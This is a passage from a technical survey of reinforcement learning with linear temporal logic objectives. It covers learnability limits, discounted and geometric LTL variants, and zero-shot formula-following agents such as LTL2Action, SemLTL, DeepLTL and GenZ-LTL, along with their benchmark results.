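Yang and colleagues tested 15 algorithms, combining each of five ways of deriving a reward from a formula with each of three tabular learning methods. One of the rewards comes from *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) and uses one discount factor for accepting automaton states and another for the rest.

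In one of the two environments, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and training from 10 to 100,000 steps, and measured how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best. For every p, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 as training got longer. The number of steps needed for a 90% success rate increased steeply as p fell. The results were similar in a grid world with traps, where the agent's moves often failed.

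No experiment could prove the theorem, and these algorithms did eventually learn. But the results show that, in practice, a designer who doesn't know p can't tell whether training has gone on long enough.

The theorem also doesn't rule out guarantees in the limit. An agent that keeps trying both actions will eventually leave the start and find out which is right. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) pursues this kind of guarantee for the task of reaching a set of states, to which other LTL tasks can be reduced. The paper justifies settling for the limit by arguing that PAC methods need parameters of the environment that are usually unknown. However, a guarantee in the limit provides no stopping point for training.

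### Changing the task so that the distant future matters less

An agent can be guaranteed to learn a finitary formula, which is one whose truth is decided by a fixed deadline. Yang and colleagues run the formula's automaton alongside the environment, give a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts, and apply an existing algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Their bound on the number of samples can grow with the fourth power of the deadline and the square of the automaton's size.

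However, the deadline doesn't help the agent find the right action in the pair of environments. If the agent has 1,000 steps to reach the goal and p is one in a million, the right action succeeds about 0.1% of the time and the wrong one never does. For ε = 0.01, both count as near-optimal, so an agent that has learned nothing meets the guarantee.

Littman and colleagues use random deadlines instead. In their geometric LTL, each temporal operator has a fixed probability of expiring at every step. An "always" succeeds if nothing has gone wrong by the time it expires. If a pole has a one-in-a-million chance of falling at each step, it will eventually fall, so *G up* has probability 0 under standard LTL. Under geometric LTL, with a 10% chance of the operator expiring at each step, the probability is above 0.9999. A small error in the agent's estimate of the risk then causes only a small error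 in the satisfaction probability.

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of LTL in which a trace gets a score between 0 and 1. With discount factor λ, a trace scores λⁿ on *F goal* if the agent first reaches the goal at step n. It scores 1 − λᵐ on *G ¬nail* if the agent first touches a nail at step m, or 1 if the agent never does. A conjunction gets the lower of its two parts' scores.

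These scores can be higher for a trace that violates the original formula than for one that satisfies it. Take *F goal ∧ G ¬nail* with λ = 0.99. A route that avoids every nail and reaches the goal at step 100 scores 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A route that touches a nail at step 60 and reaches the goal at step 80 scores the lower of 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.447 and 1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.453, which is 0.447. An agent that maximises the score would therefore choose the second route, even though touching a nail violates the formula in ordinary LTL.

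Alur and colleagues prove that discounted LTL has a PAC learning algorithm. With λ = 0.99, anything after step 459 can change the score by at most 0.01, so the agent can ignore it. But their general construction stores the whole history of true propositions in the state, and with three propositions the number of possible histories grows eightfold at every step. If all the operators share one discount factor, a reward machine can give the exact score, and finite memory is enough. With different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory. In their example, how long the agent should stay in one state depends on how long it happened to spend in the previous one, which has no upper limit.

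### Why these versions are learnable

Yang and colleagues (2023) give a general condition, uniform continuity, that covers all these cases. An objective is a rule that gives every infinite trace a score. It is uniformly continuous if, for any tolerance, there is a number of steps H such that any two traces that agree for the first H steps have scores that differ by at most that tolerance. A learner can then ignore everything after step H, add the history so far to the state, and use an algorithm for tasks of fixed length.

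*F goal* doesn't meet this condition. Two traces can agree for any number of steps before one reaches the goal and the other never does, so one scores 1 and the other 0. Discounted reward meets the condition. If rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the rewards after step 917 add at most 0.01 to the return.

Continuity implies that enough samples exist, but an algorithm also has to calculate H. Yang and colleagues prove that it can do so whenever the objective is computable, meaning that a program can approximate the score of any trace to any required accuracy. They show that reward machines, the reward of Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, and geometric LTL are computable. Computability is sufficient but not necessary, although they know of no learnable objective in the literature that lacks it.

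The value of H can still be impractically large. For geometric LTL, the proof relies on all the operators expiring at the same step. If each operator has a 1% chance of expiring per step and the tolerance is 0.01, H is about 460 steps for a formula with one operator, 46,000 for two, and 4.6 million for three.

This result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem because, for rewards derived from a formula, it guarantees only the return, not the probability of satisfying the formula. Under the reward of Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, maximizing the return is sure to maximize that probability only if the discount factors are close enough to 1, and how close they must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

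### Knowing something about the environment

A designer who wants to keep the original formula can instead supply information about the environment, such as a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. If that bound is 0.001, 3,000 attempts have at least a 95% chance of revealing any given possible transition. A transition that hasn't appeared by then is probably impossible. Without a lower bound, no number of attempts justifies this conclusion.

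Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, use such a bound to learn which transitions are possible, then reduce the formula to reaching some states while avoiding others. Their algorithm also bounds how far the agent is from optimal after any finite number of training episodes.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, rely on a different number, the ε-recurrence time T. Under any policy whose action depends only on the current state, the agent eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves. Within T steps, with probability at least 1 − ε, the agent has visited every state in such a group twice, so its behavior up to that point shows what it will keep doing forever. In the pair of environments with p at one in a million, T is about 3 million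 steps for ε = 0.05.

Given T, the algorithm explores much as R-MAX does. It treats any action tried fewer than k times as certain to succeed, plans the best policy on that basis, follows it for T steps, and updates its model. It stops when the policy can no longer reach an insufficiently tried action within T steps. The final policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ.

Perez and colleagues tested this on a small slippery grid with a trap, where the agent had to keep returning to two squares forever. The product with the automaton had 12 states and four actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula for k requires about 71 million attempts at each action in each state. Training took about 40 minutes. The theorem guarantees only that the satisfaction probability is within 0.3 of the best, with 90% confidence, but every policy they observed was optimal.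 In a second test, on a chain of eight states, a much smaller k was usually enough.

If the designer knows only the smallest transition probability, p_min, Perez and colleagues give an upper bound on T for an environment with |S| states:

$$T\le 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\!\big(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\big)}.$$

For 12 states, p_min = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, this is about 22 billion steps. A lower bound on probabilities is enough for a guarantee in theory, but using it this way is impractical in all but the smallest environments.

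Another option is for the algorithm to return a policy together with a bound on its distance from the optimum. Yang and colleagues cite a method by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) that does this within a time limit. The bound may be tight on an easy problem, but on a hard one it may be 1, which is uninformative.

### Starting from a belief about the environment

Bayesian methods replace a definite assumption with a prior over possible environments. They aim to do well on average over that prior, not in every environment.

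In the pair of environments, suppose the prior treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaged over this prior, the probability that the agent never leaves the start in 10,000 attempts is 1/10,001. The very small values of p that rule out a worst-case guarantee therefore hardly affect the average. But if p is one in a million, the agent will most likely still be guessing after 10,000 attempts.

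Hau and Abate's method keeps such a belief and updates it after every step. In small environments, it starts from a Dirichlet prior and counts observed transitions. In continuous environments, it trains several neural networks to predict the next state and gives more weight to those that predict well. To choose an action, the planner repeatedly draws a possible environment from the belief and simulates what would happen there, tracking both the automaton state and how the belief would change. The planner can therefore value an action for what the agent would learn from it.

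They tested the Bayesian agent on a slippery 10 by 10 grid and on Cart-Pole, and compared it with a version that learns without a model of the environment. On the task of visiting three places in order, both agents satisfied the formula in more than 99% of tests, but the Bayesian agent needed 75 training episodes and the other 125. On the task of visiting two places while avoiding a third, the Bayesian agent succeeded in 99.4% of tests and the other in 96.8%. Both performed perfectly on Cart-Pole, where the Bayesian agent needed 180 episodes on the simpler of two tasks and the other needed 250. These counts exclude the simulations that the Bayesian agent runs before every action.

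The belief wasn't the only reason for the improvement. Without reward shaping, the Bayesian agent needed 175 episodes on the three-place task, more than the agent it was compared with. A planner that ignored the automaton state satisfied the formula only 8% of the time after 75 episodes.

Hau and Abate also used the learned model during training to reject actions whose estimated probability of breaking the formula at the next step was too high. This reduced the average number of violations over 40 episodes from 21.5 to 18.7. They don't prove how many samples the method needs, and neither test environment contains the very rare but decisive transitions that make the theorem's examples hard.

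### What the theorem means for deep learning

The positive guarantees don't extend to most deep reinforcement learning. They depend on the number of states, which is enormous or infinite if the agent sees camera images. A deep network trained on ordinary discounted reward usually has no PAC guarantee either, so switching to an LTL formula doesn't lose one. The impossibility result still applies, because it covers any procedure that turns a finite set of samples into a policy. A neural network might guess correctly about transitions it has never seen if they resemble ones it has, but nothing guarantees that they do.

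Testing a trained policy has the same limitation. Suppose a policy keeps a pole upright for a million steps. At 95% confidence, its risk of falling could still be as high as about three in a million per step. At that risk, the pole is certain to fall eventually, so the policy satisfies *G up* with probability 0. It would still keep the pole up for 10,000 steps with a probability of about 97%, so the test is good evidence for a formula that requires only 10,000 steps.

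## How can a network read a formula it has never seen?

Each agent described so far learns to satisfy a single formula. If an agent has learned to get the key and then reach the door, a designer who now wants the door first has to restart training. A more useful agent would take the formula as an input alongside its observations and carry out formulas that were not in its training, with no further learning (zero-shot execution). This is difficult because training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible formulas. One family of test tasks below has more than 5 × 10³⁹ members.

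### Many tasks, one value function each

In *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) trained one agent on a fixed list of tasks. Their program progresses every task under every possible set of true propositions, then repeats this on the results until no new formulas appear. For the tasks F(b ∧ F c) and F(d ∧ F c), the only new formula is F c, so the agent learns three Q-functions, one per formula.

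Each step in the environment updates all three, whichever task the agent is working on. If a step from s to s′ turns formula ψ into ψ′, the update is

$$Q_\psi(s,a)\leftarrow Q_\psi(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\psi'}(s',a')-Q_\psi(s,a)\Big),$$

where α is the learning rate and r is 1 if ψ′ is true and 0 otherwise. (If ψ′ is true or false, the term for future reward drops out.) When the agent reaches b, the Q-function for F(b ∧ F c) takes its estimate of future reward from the one for F c. Anything the agent has learned about reaching c therefore helps with both tasks. With a table for each Q-function, the method converges to an optimal policy for every task on the list.

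Toro Icarte and colleagues tested a neural-network version on ten crafting tasks in a Minecraft-like grid, where it reached the optimum. They then rewrote the tasks so that the agent could collect materials in any order. This raised the best possible reward by 8% and the number of Q-functions from 27 to 34. In the worst case, the number of Q-functions grows exponentially with the length of the formulas. The method also can't take new instructions without more training, because a formula that is neither on the list nor left over from one on the list has no Q-function.

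### One policy with the formula in its state

Vaezipoor and colleagues replaced the separate Q-functions with a single policy network that takes the formula as input. Their method, LTL2Action, draws a new formula at the start of every training episode and progresses it after every step. The resulting MDP works like the product MDP, except that each state (s, φ) pairs an environment state with the remaining formula instead of an automaton state. The episode ends as soon as the formula becomes true or false, with the usual reward of +1 for true and −1 for false.

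They prove that a policy that depends only on s and φ can earn as much reward as the best policy with a memory of the whole episode. Progression preserves the meaning of the formula, so the agent gets each reward at the same time as it would if a program checked the full history. Every MDP of this kind also has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. An earlier method by Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020) gave the agent the original formula throughout, so a recurrent network had to learn to remember which parts were done.

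The theorem establishes what input the best policy needs, but it doesn't prove that training will find this policy or that a network trained on some formulas will handle others.

### The locked doors

A simpler design would give the agent only its next subgoal. With twelve propositions, the agent would need to learn to reach only twelve places, and the program could chain these skills for any formula.

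Vaezipoor and colleagues use a small two-room grid to show what this loses. One room contains a blue square and a red square, and the other a blue square and a green square. Each room's door locks once the agent enters, so it can visit only one room. The task is equally likely to be F(blue ∧ F red) or F(blue ∧ F green).

In both cases the next subgoal is "go to blue". An agent that receives only this instruction can't tell which room the task requires, so its success rate can't exceed 50%, however long it trains. An agent that receives the whole formula learns to pick the right room every time. Vaezipoor and colleagues call methods that consider only the next subgoal "myopic", because they complete it without regard to what must follow. Where no doors lock, myopia may only slow the agent down, as it did for the hierarchical agent that always went to the nearest coffee machine.

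### Turning a formula into numbers

The policy network needs a fixed-length list of numbers, but formulas vary in length. LTL2Action runs a graph neural network on the formula's syntax tree. In the tree for F(key ∧ X F door), the outer F is the root and ∧ is its child. The left branch of ∧ is *key*, and the right branch is X, then F, then *door*.

Each node starts with a code for its operator or proposition. In every round, each node combines its own vector with those of the nodes directly below it:

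$$x_v^{(t+1)}=\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\sum_{u\in N_r(v)}\frac{1}{|N_r(v)|}\,W_r\,x_u^{(t)}\Big).$$

Here $x_v^{(t)}$ is the vector of node v after t rounds, and $N_r(v)$ is the set of nodes that feed into v by edges of type r. Each edge type has its own matrix of learned weights, $W_r$. There are four types: from a node to itself, from the operand of a one-place operator such as F, from the left operand of a two-place operator, and from its right operand. Separate weights for left and right matter because *a U b* and *b U a* are different instructions.

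Information moves up one level per round. In the example, *key* reaches the root after two rounds and *door* after four. After eight rounds, the root's vector of 32 numbers goes to the policy network as the encoding of the whole formula. Anything more than eight levels below the root has no effect on this encoding. Vaezipoor and colleagues found no apparent harm from this, probably because the parts that matter soonest tend to be near the root, and progression brings the others closer as the agent completes subgoals.

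### Practice without an environment

If the whole agent is trained together from the start, the encoder has to learn what formulas mean while the rest of the agent is still learning how to move. Vaezipoor and colleagues therefore train the encoder first, in an environment with a single state. The agent has one action for each proposition, which makes that proposition true for one step and all others false. If the formula is ¬nail U key, choosing *key* completes it, choosing *nail* violates it, and choosing *door* wastes a step. Discounting rewards the agent for finishing quickly.

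They then move the encoder to the real environment and train a new policy network around it. This made learning faster in LetterWorld, the grid described below. But the agent learns nothing about routes or locked doors in the single-state environment, because no two propositions are ever true together there and all of them are equally easy to reach. The formulas used there also have to resemble those of the real tasks. *Logic-VLA* (2026) instead trains a graph encoder to predict how strongly behaviour satisfies a signal temporal logic formula, and then connects it to a robot controller that works from camera images.

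### LetterWorld and ZoneEnv

Vaezipoor and colleagues introduced two test environments that later papers have reused. LetterWorld is a 7-by-7 grid with 12 letters, each on two squares. The agent sees the whole grid and has 75 steps. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot steers and accelerates on a walled plane with eight coloured circles, two of each colour, and has 1,000 steps. The layout is random in every episode.

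The formulas came from two families:

- **Partially ordered tasks** combine up to four sequences of letters, each up to five long. The agent can work on the sequences in parallel but must keep the order within each one. This family has the 5 × 10³⁹ members.
- **Avoidance tasks** combine up to two sequences of up to three letters, and also forbid a letter at each stage, as in ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d)). There are more than 970 million of them.

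Most test formulas from these families were new to the agent. Vaezipoor and colleagues also tested formulas larger than any in training. For avoidance tasks in LetterWorld, the average total reward over 30 training runs was:

| Agent | Same size as in training | One sequence of six | Three sequences of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, pretrained | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Graph network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
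| Recurrent network with progression | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Recurrent network without progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |
| Myopic | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

These figures are averages that count a success as 1, a violation as −1 and running out of time as 0, so they are not success rates. An average of 0.64 could mean 64% successes and no violations, or 82% successes and 18% violations.

The graph network handled sequences twice as long as in training almost perfectly, but its reward fell to between 0.57 and 0.64 when a third parallel sequence was added. The difference probably comes from progression, which reduces a sequence of six subgoals to a familiar sequence of three once the agent has completed the first three. With three parallel sequences, the agent faces a kind of formula it never trained on from the start of every episode until it finishes one of them. On these tasks the myopic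 agent did about as well, and the recurrent network with progression had a higher discounted return than either graph network, which suggests that it finished faster.

On partially ordered tasks, the graph networks scored at least 0.97 even with sequences of 15 letters or with 12 sequences at once. High scores are fairly easy to get here because nothing can violate these tasks. An agent that keeps making progress only has to finish in time, and even the myopic agent scored at least 0.94. Reading the whole formula mainly saved steps. On tasks of the training size, the graph networks' discounted return of 0.48 corresponds to finishing in about 12 steps, and the myopic agent's 0.40 to about 15.

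In ZoneEnv, the formulas had a single sequence of one or two zones. The graph networks completed almost all of these tasks, while the myopic agent often ran out of time.

All of these tests use propositions that the agent knows from training. In a small additional experiment, Vaezipoor and colleagues gave each letter a random code of three numbers, which was the same in the grid and in the formula. An agent trained on 12 letters averaged 0.61 when tested on 12 new ones, compared with −0.37 for random moves. It had evidently learned to match codes in the formula with codes in the grid. A designer can't rely on this kind of matching with a robot unless the robot's observations and formulas represent objects in matching ways.

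### Training the encoder on its own reward

LTL2Action is still a standard point of comparison, and *Jaxolotl* (2026), a benchmark suite for such agents, includes it. In *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Kan (2026) keep LTL2Action's syntax trees and progression but change the encoder. Their network, LOTUS, adds attention to weigh the parts of a formula against each other. LTL2Action's encoder learns only through corrections passed back from the policy network, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat the encoding itself as a kind of action. Their encoder samples an encoding at random from a range around its best guess, and training makes encodings that led to reward more likely. Another loss term pulls two formulas' encodings together if the formulas bring similar rewards and progress to similar formulas.

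They retrained LTL2Action and found the same weakness on avoidance tasks with more sequences. LTL2Action averaged 0.54 in LetterWorld and 0.55 in ZoneEnv, while LOTUS averaged 0.65 and 0.74, but neither improvement is significant by their own statistical test. Across all the tasks in these two environments, 11 comparisons with LTL2Action were not ties, and three of those were significant at the 5% level. The evidence for LOTUS is stronger on four simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a toilet lid, where all eight comparisons with LTL2Action were significant.

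Zhang and colleagues also lengthened the partially ordered tasks in LetterWorld until every agent failed:

| Subgoals | LTL2Action | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 35 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

They conclude that their encoder can represent at most 35 subgoals. The step limit may be part of the explanation, though. If they kept LetterWorld's original limit of 75 steps, an agent with 35 subgoals would have about two steps for each, and the nearest copy of a letter is often further away than that.

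Despite the word "universal" in the title, LOTUS handles only tasks that a finite trace can complete, as LTL2Action does.

### Reading the state of an automaton

An LDBA can track infinite tasks, but most programs that build one only number its states. A network can't learn much from these numbers, since state 17 means something different in every automaton. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) uses a translation that labels each state with two formulas instead. The main formula is what remains of the whole task. The breakpoint formula tracks the current round of anything the agent must do infinitely often, and resets after each accepting visit.

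Take F red ∧ G F(yellow ∧ X yellow), which requires the agent to visit red once and to be on yellow for two steps in a row infinitely often. Writing *twice* for yellow ∧ X yellow, the states are:

| State | Main formula | Breakpoint formula | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | F red ∧ G F twice | none | red leads to q1 |
| q1 | G F twice | none | the agent can jump to q2 |
| q2 | G F twice | F twice | yellow leads to q3 |
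| q3 | G F twice | yellow ∨ F twice | yellow leads to q4, anything else to q2 |
| q4 (accepting) | G F twice | true | the breakpoint formula resets to F twice |

The main formula is the same from q1 onwards, so the agent also needs the breakpoint formula to tell whether it has just spent one step on yellow. The program can compute each label from the previous one, so it builds only the states that the agent reaches.

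SemLTL, a method by Abate and colleagues, calculates a fixed list of numbers from these formulas instead of training a graph network to encode them. Some of the numbers are based on "trueness", a rough measure of how easy a formula is to satisfy. The program replaces each temporal part with an independent yes-or-no variable and finds the share of combinations that make the formula true. F red ∧ F G yellow has two such parts, and only one of the four combinations makes both true, so its trueness is 0.25. After a visit to red, F G yellow remains, with a trueness of 0.5, so the agent receives +0.25 for red and 0 for yellow. If the agent later jumps to the state that checks G yellow, leaving yellow scores −0.5 because the formula becomes false.

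Trueness is crude, since F red ∧ G ¬red also gets 0.25 even though no trace satisfies it. It also measures only the effect of the next event. To account for later events, a second group of numbers estimates, for each pair of propositions, how much the second will matter once the first has occurred. In the same example, yellow scores 1 after red, and red scores 0, so the agent can take yellow into account while it is still choosing a route to red. The estimate does not capture order, however. If F(b ∧ F c) will remain after *a*, then *b* and *c* both score 1.

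Abate and colleagues tested this with a version of the locked doors. Two one-way conveyor belts lead to rooms that both contain a parcel, but one room also has a hammer and the other has a wrench. The agent has to fetch a parcel and then a specific tool. It succeeded half the time with trueness alone, but quickly learned to choose the right belt when it also had the second group of numbers.

They also compared SemLTL with LTL2Action in LetterWorld and in a harder ZoneEnv with eight colours and one zone of each. The success rates on finite tasks, averaged over five training runs, were:

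| Environment and task | Average automaton size | LTL2Action | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, small tasks from earlier work | 9 states | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| LetterWorld, choice of three sequences, changing letters to avoid | 233 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| LetterWorld, choice of six sequences, one letter to avoid throughout | 1,072 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| ZoneEnv, small tasks from earlier work | 9 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
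| ZoneEnv, choice of three sequences, changing zones to avoid | 83 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| ZoneEnv, choice of eight sequences, one zone to avoid throughout | 1,162 | 0.39 | 0.79 |

On the tasks with more than a thousand automaton states, SemLTL built fewer than seven states per episode on average.

For finite tasks there is no breakpoint formula, so both agents work from the same progressed formula and differ only in how they encode it. The LetterWorld comparison somewhat favours SemLTL, because Abate and colleagues trained it on a series of increasingly hard tasks that included "or", but trained LTL2Action on single sequences. They had tried similar series for LTL2Action and found no benefit. In ZoneEnv, both agents trained on the same finite tasks and the gap was still large, which is better evidence that the calculated numbers are easier to learn from than a syntax tree. But the numbers are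 a less flexible encoding, because the list has entries for every pair of propositions. A new proposition changes the list's length, so the network would need retraining.

The results for infinite tasks are harder to interpret, because no test run can show that an agent will go on forever. Abate and colleagues instead count visits to accepting states. One ZoneEnv task was to visit five zones in order and then stay in another. SemLTL averaged 2,503 accepting visits on this task in runs of 5,000 steps. Once the agent has jumped, every step it spends in the final zone counts as a visit. The average could mean that the agent settled there about halfway through every run, or that it settled almost at once in half the runs and never in the others.

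The training reward uses ordinary discounting, so it can favour frequent visits over reliable ones. Abate and colleagues chose it over eventual discounting because they found it gave a better training signal.

Jackermeier and Abate's DeepLTL, which searches the automaton for a path to follow, matched SemLTL on small tasks, but on most of the larger finite tasks it failed to choose even one action within ten minutes. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) also replace the formula given to the policy with a sequence of conditions taken from the automaton.

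## How can automaton paths guide an agent through an unseen task?

LTL2Action and SemLTL give the policy network a description of everything that remains to be done, so the network has to learn what the description means as well as how to move. In another group of methods, the automaton handles the logic, and the network learns only to carry out short goals, such as "reach green, and stay off blue until then". When a new formula arrives, a program translates it into an automaton, lists the paths that lead to acceptance, picks one, and passes its steps to the network as goals. These methods differ in how much of the path they give the network.

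### Choosing a path

Take the task (F green ∨ F yellow) ∧ G ¬blue: reach green or yellow, and never touch blue. Jackermeier and Abate use it as an example in ZoneEnv, where a robot drives among coloured zones. Besides the dead state, the automaton needs two states:

- From the initial state q0, green or yellow leads to q1, and blue leads to the dead state.
- The automaton stays in the accepting state q1 until the robot touches blue, which leads to the dead state.

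Every accepting run goes from q0 to q1 and stays there. Edges on this path give the conditions to reach, and edges that leave it give the conditions to avoid. The robot can take the edge to q1 by reaching either green or yellow while avoiding blue.

The program chooses with the value function, which training produces along with the policy. It estimates the return the agent can expect from its current position if it pursues a given goal. Suppose the reward is +1 for completing the goal and −1 for touching blue, with a discount factor of 0.998. Green is 100 steps away behind a blue zone, and the robot gets there 60% of the time and otherwise hits blue after 50 steps. Yellow is 200 steps away across mostly open ground, and the robot gets there 95% of the time and otherwise hits blue after 50 steps. The values are:

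- green: 0.6 × 0.998¹⁰⁰ − 0.4 × 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13
- yellow: 0.95 × 0.998²⁰⁰ − 0.05 × 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.59

The program therefore sends the robot to yellow. If it ignored blue and compared only how quickly the robot could reach green or yellow, green would score 0.82 and yellow 0.67, and the robot would head for green, towards the blue zone. Avoiding blue on the way would then be much harder than choosing yellow at the start.

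A weakness of GCRL-LTL, a method by Qiu, Mao and Zhu (2023), is that it ignores forbidden propositions when scoring paths. It trains a policy to reach one proposition at a time and scores a path by adding up −log v over the steps, where v is the estimated value of each step. A path with steps worth 0.8 and 0.5 therefore scores the same as a single step worth 0.4. The program considers forbidden propositions only once the agent is moving. If the agent then seems likely to enter a forbidden zone, the program blocks the action that leads there.

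Jackermeier and Abate tested this with the task (¬blue U (green ∨ yellow)) ∧ F magenta, in a layout where green was the dangerous choice. Their method, DeepLTL, succeeded in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 50.2% for LTL2Action and 9.2% for GCRL-LTL.

Because of the discount factor, the program can still choose a riskier route if it is much shorter. Jackermeier and Abate accept this because they want agents that finish quickly. They describe a version with eventual discounting but don't test it.

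### Showing the network the whole path

DeepLTL gives the policy the complete path. An assignment is a set of propositions that are true at the same step. For a path through automaton states q₁, q₂, …, step i has a set of assignments to reach and a set to avoid:

$$A_i^+=\{a:\delta(q_i,a)=q_{i+1}\},\qquad A_i^-=\{a:\delta(q_i,a)\notin\{q_i,q_{i+1}\}\}.$$

In the key-door-nails task, the agent must first reach the assignment {key} or {key, door} while avoiding every assignment that contains *nail*. It must then reach {door} or {key, door} while avoiding the same assignments. After that, it only has to stay off nails. Accepting paths are infinite, so the program repeats the final loop a fixed number of times and then cuts the sequence off.

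The network encodes the sequence as follows:

1. It looks up a learned vector φ(a) for each assignment.
2. It adds up the vectors in each set and transforms the total, giving $e_A=\rho\big(\sum_{a\in A}\phi(a)\big)$. The order of the assignments therefore makes no difference.
3. It joins the two resulting vectors for each step, one for the assignments to reach and one for those to avoid.
4. A recurrent network reads the steps from last to first, so the current goal comes last and can have the most influence.

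The policy combines the recurrent network's output with its observations to choose an action. When Jackermeier and Abate replaced the recurrent network with a small transformer, success rates fell on all six of their ZoneEnv tasks, in one case from 91% to 46%. They had expected the simpler recurrent network to do better because most of the sequences have only 2 to 15 items.

Each training episode gives the agent a random sequence rather than a formula. The agent earns +1 for completing the sequence and −1 for meeting an assignment it should avoid. The sequences get harder as the agent improves. In LetterWorld, the grid of letters, training starts with one letter to reach and one to avoid. Once the agent succeeds 95% of the time, it gets goals with up to two alternatives to reach and two to avoid. Later sequences have two steps, and finally three.

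Avoiding every assignment that leaves the chosen path can be too strict, because some lead to another good path. At test time, DeepLTL therefore avoids only assignments that would lower the estimated value by at least 0.4.

### Tasks that never end

Some accepting paths, such as those for *F G blue*, include a jump. DeepLTL lets the agent jump only if the jump is the next step of the chosen path and would not make the next goal fail immediately. Training in ZoneEnv includes goals that require the agent to jump and then stay on one colour.

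On *F G blue*, DeepLTL stayed on blue for an average of 563 steps after its jump, compared with 266 for GCRL-LTL. GCRL-LTL doesn't learn when to jump, so Jackermeier and Abate made it jump as soon as it entered the blue zone. On *G F blue ∧ G F green*, which requires visiting both colours repeatedly forever, DeepLTL completed 4.2 rounds per episode and GCRL-LTL completed 3.1.

On finite tasks, the averages over five training runs were:

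| Environment | Measure | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, five tasks | Success rate | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| | Steps to finish | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| ZoneEnv, six tasks | Success rate | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Steps to finish | 334 | 347 | 227 |

DeepLTL outperformed GCRL-LTL more in how few steps it took than in how often it succeeded. GCRL-LTL's policy is given only the next proposition, so the agent can't choose a route to one zone that also brings it closer to the zone after that.

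DeepLTL also handled longer sequences than it had trained on. In LetterWorld, its success rate was 95% on tasks that required reaching six letters in order while avoiding a different letter at each stage, compared with 62% for GCRL-LTL and 13% for LTL2Action. DeepLTL succeeded 98% of the time on a formula whose automaton had 656 states, but only 82% of the time on a much shorter formula, ¬(a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e) U (f ∧ F g). Each letter appears on two squares, so the shorter formula puts ten of the grid's 49 squares off limits until the agent reaches f. A task with a larger automaton can therefore be easier.

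### One subgoal at a time

In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent learns better if it sees only the next step. With 12 letters, there are only 12 single letters to reach, but 12 × 11 × 11 = 1,452 sequences of three in which no letter comes twice in a row, even before adding letters to avoid. Their method, GenZ-LTL, needs no curriculum and trains on single subgoals, each with one assignment to reach and a set of assignments to avoid. When the agent completes a subgoal, the program draws another at random, and the episode ends at a violation or the time limit.

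GenZ-LTL also separates safety from reward. The agent earns a reward of 1 for completing a subgoal, while a separate safety signal h is −1 when the agent obeys the avoid condition and +1 when it violates it. GenZ-LTL learns two value functions, V_r for the discounted reward and V_h for the highest value of h from the current state onwards. Training maximises V_r subject to V_h ≤ 0 in every state from which the agent can still avoid a violation. In states where a violation is inevitable, it minimises V_h.

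In practice, another network learns a penalty weight λ(s) for each state, and the program picks the subgoal with the highest

$$V_r(s)-\lambda(s)\,V_h(s).$$

Guo and colleagues call avoidance a hard constraint because a violation makes the formula impossible to satisfy. But the weights and value functions are learned estimates, so the agent can still break the rule, whereas a correct shield would block the move. In ZoneEnv, the trained agents committed violations in about 1% of the finite tasks.

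The method's other main component changes the policy's input. ZoneEnv gives the robot a separate ring of distance readings for each colour. If the subgoal is to reach green while avoiding blue and yellow, the program keeps the green ring and merges the blue and yellow ones, using the shorter distance in each direction. The policy then receives one ring for "reach" and one for "avoid", whatever the colours are. In LetterWorld, the program marks each square "reach", "avoid" or "neutral" instead of showing its letter. The policy therefore only has to learn to get to one kind of place without touching another.

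As a result, the agent can handle new colours without retraining. On tasks with three zones to reach in order and two colours to avoid at each stage, GenZ-LTL succeeded 96% of the time with the four colours from training and 93% with ten.

This observation reduction requires sensors that provide separate readings for each proposition, all in the same form, and a designer who knows how to merge them. Distance readings from several coloured zones meet these conditions. A camera image does not, although Guo and colleagues suggest that a vision model could first mark the relevant parts of the image. They consider zero-shot execution an open problem when a new proposition depends on a type of reading that was not in training, such as the agent's speed.

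### Giving up on an impossible subgoal

An automaton can contain paths that are impossible in the environment. The formula ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta) allows the agent to finish where the blue and green zones overlap, but in some layouts they don't overlap. If both zones are closer than magenta, the value function may lead the agent to look for an overlap that doesn't exist.

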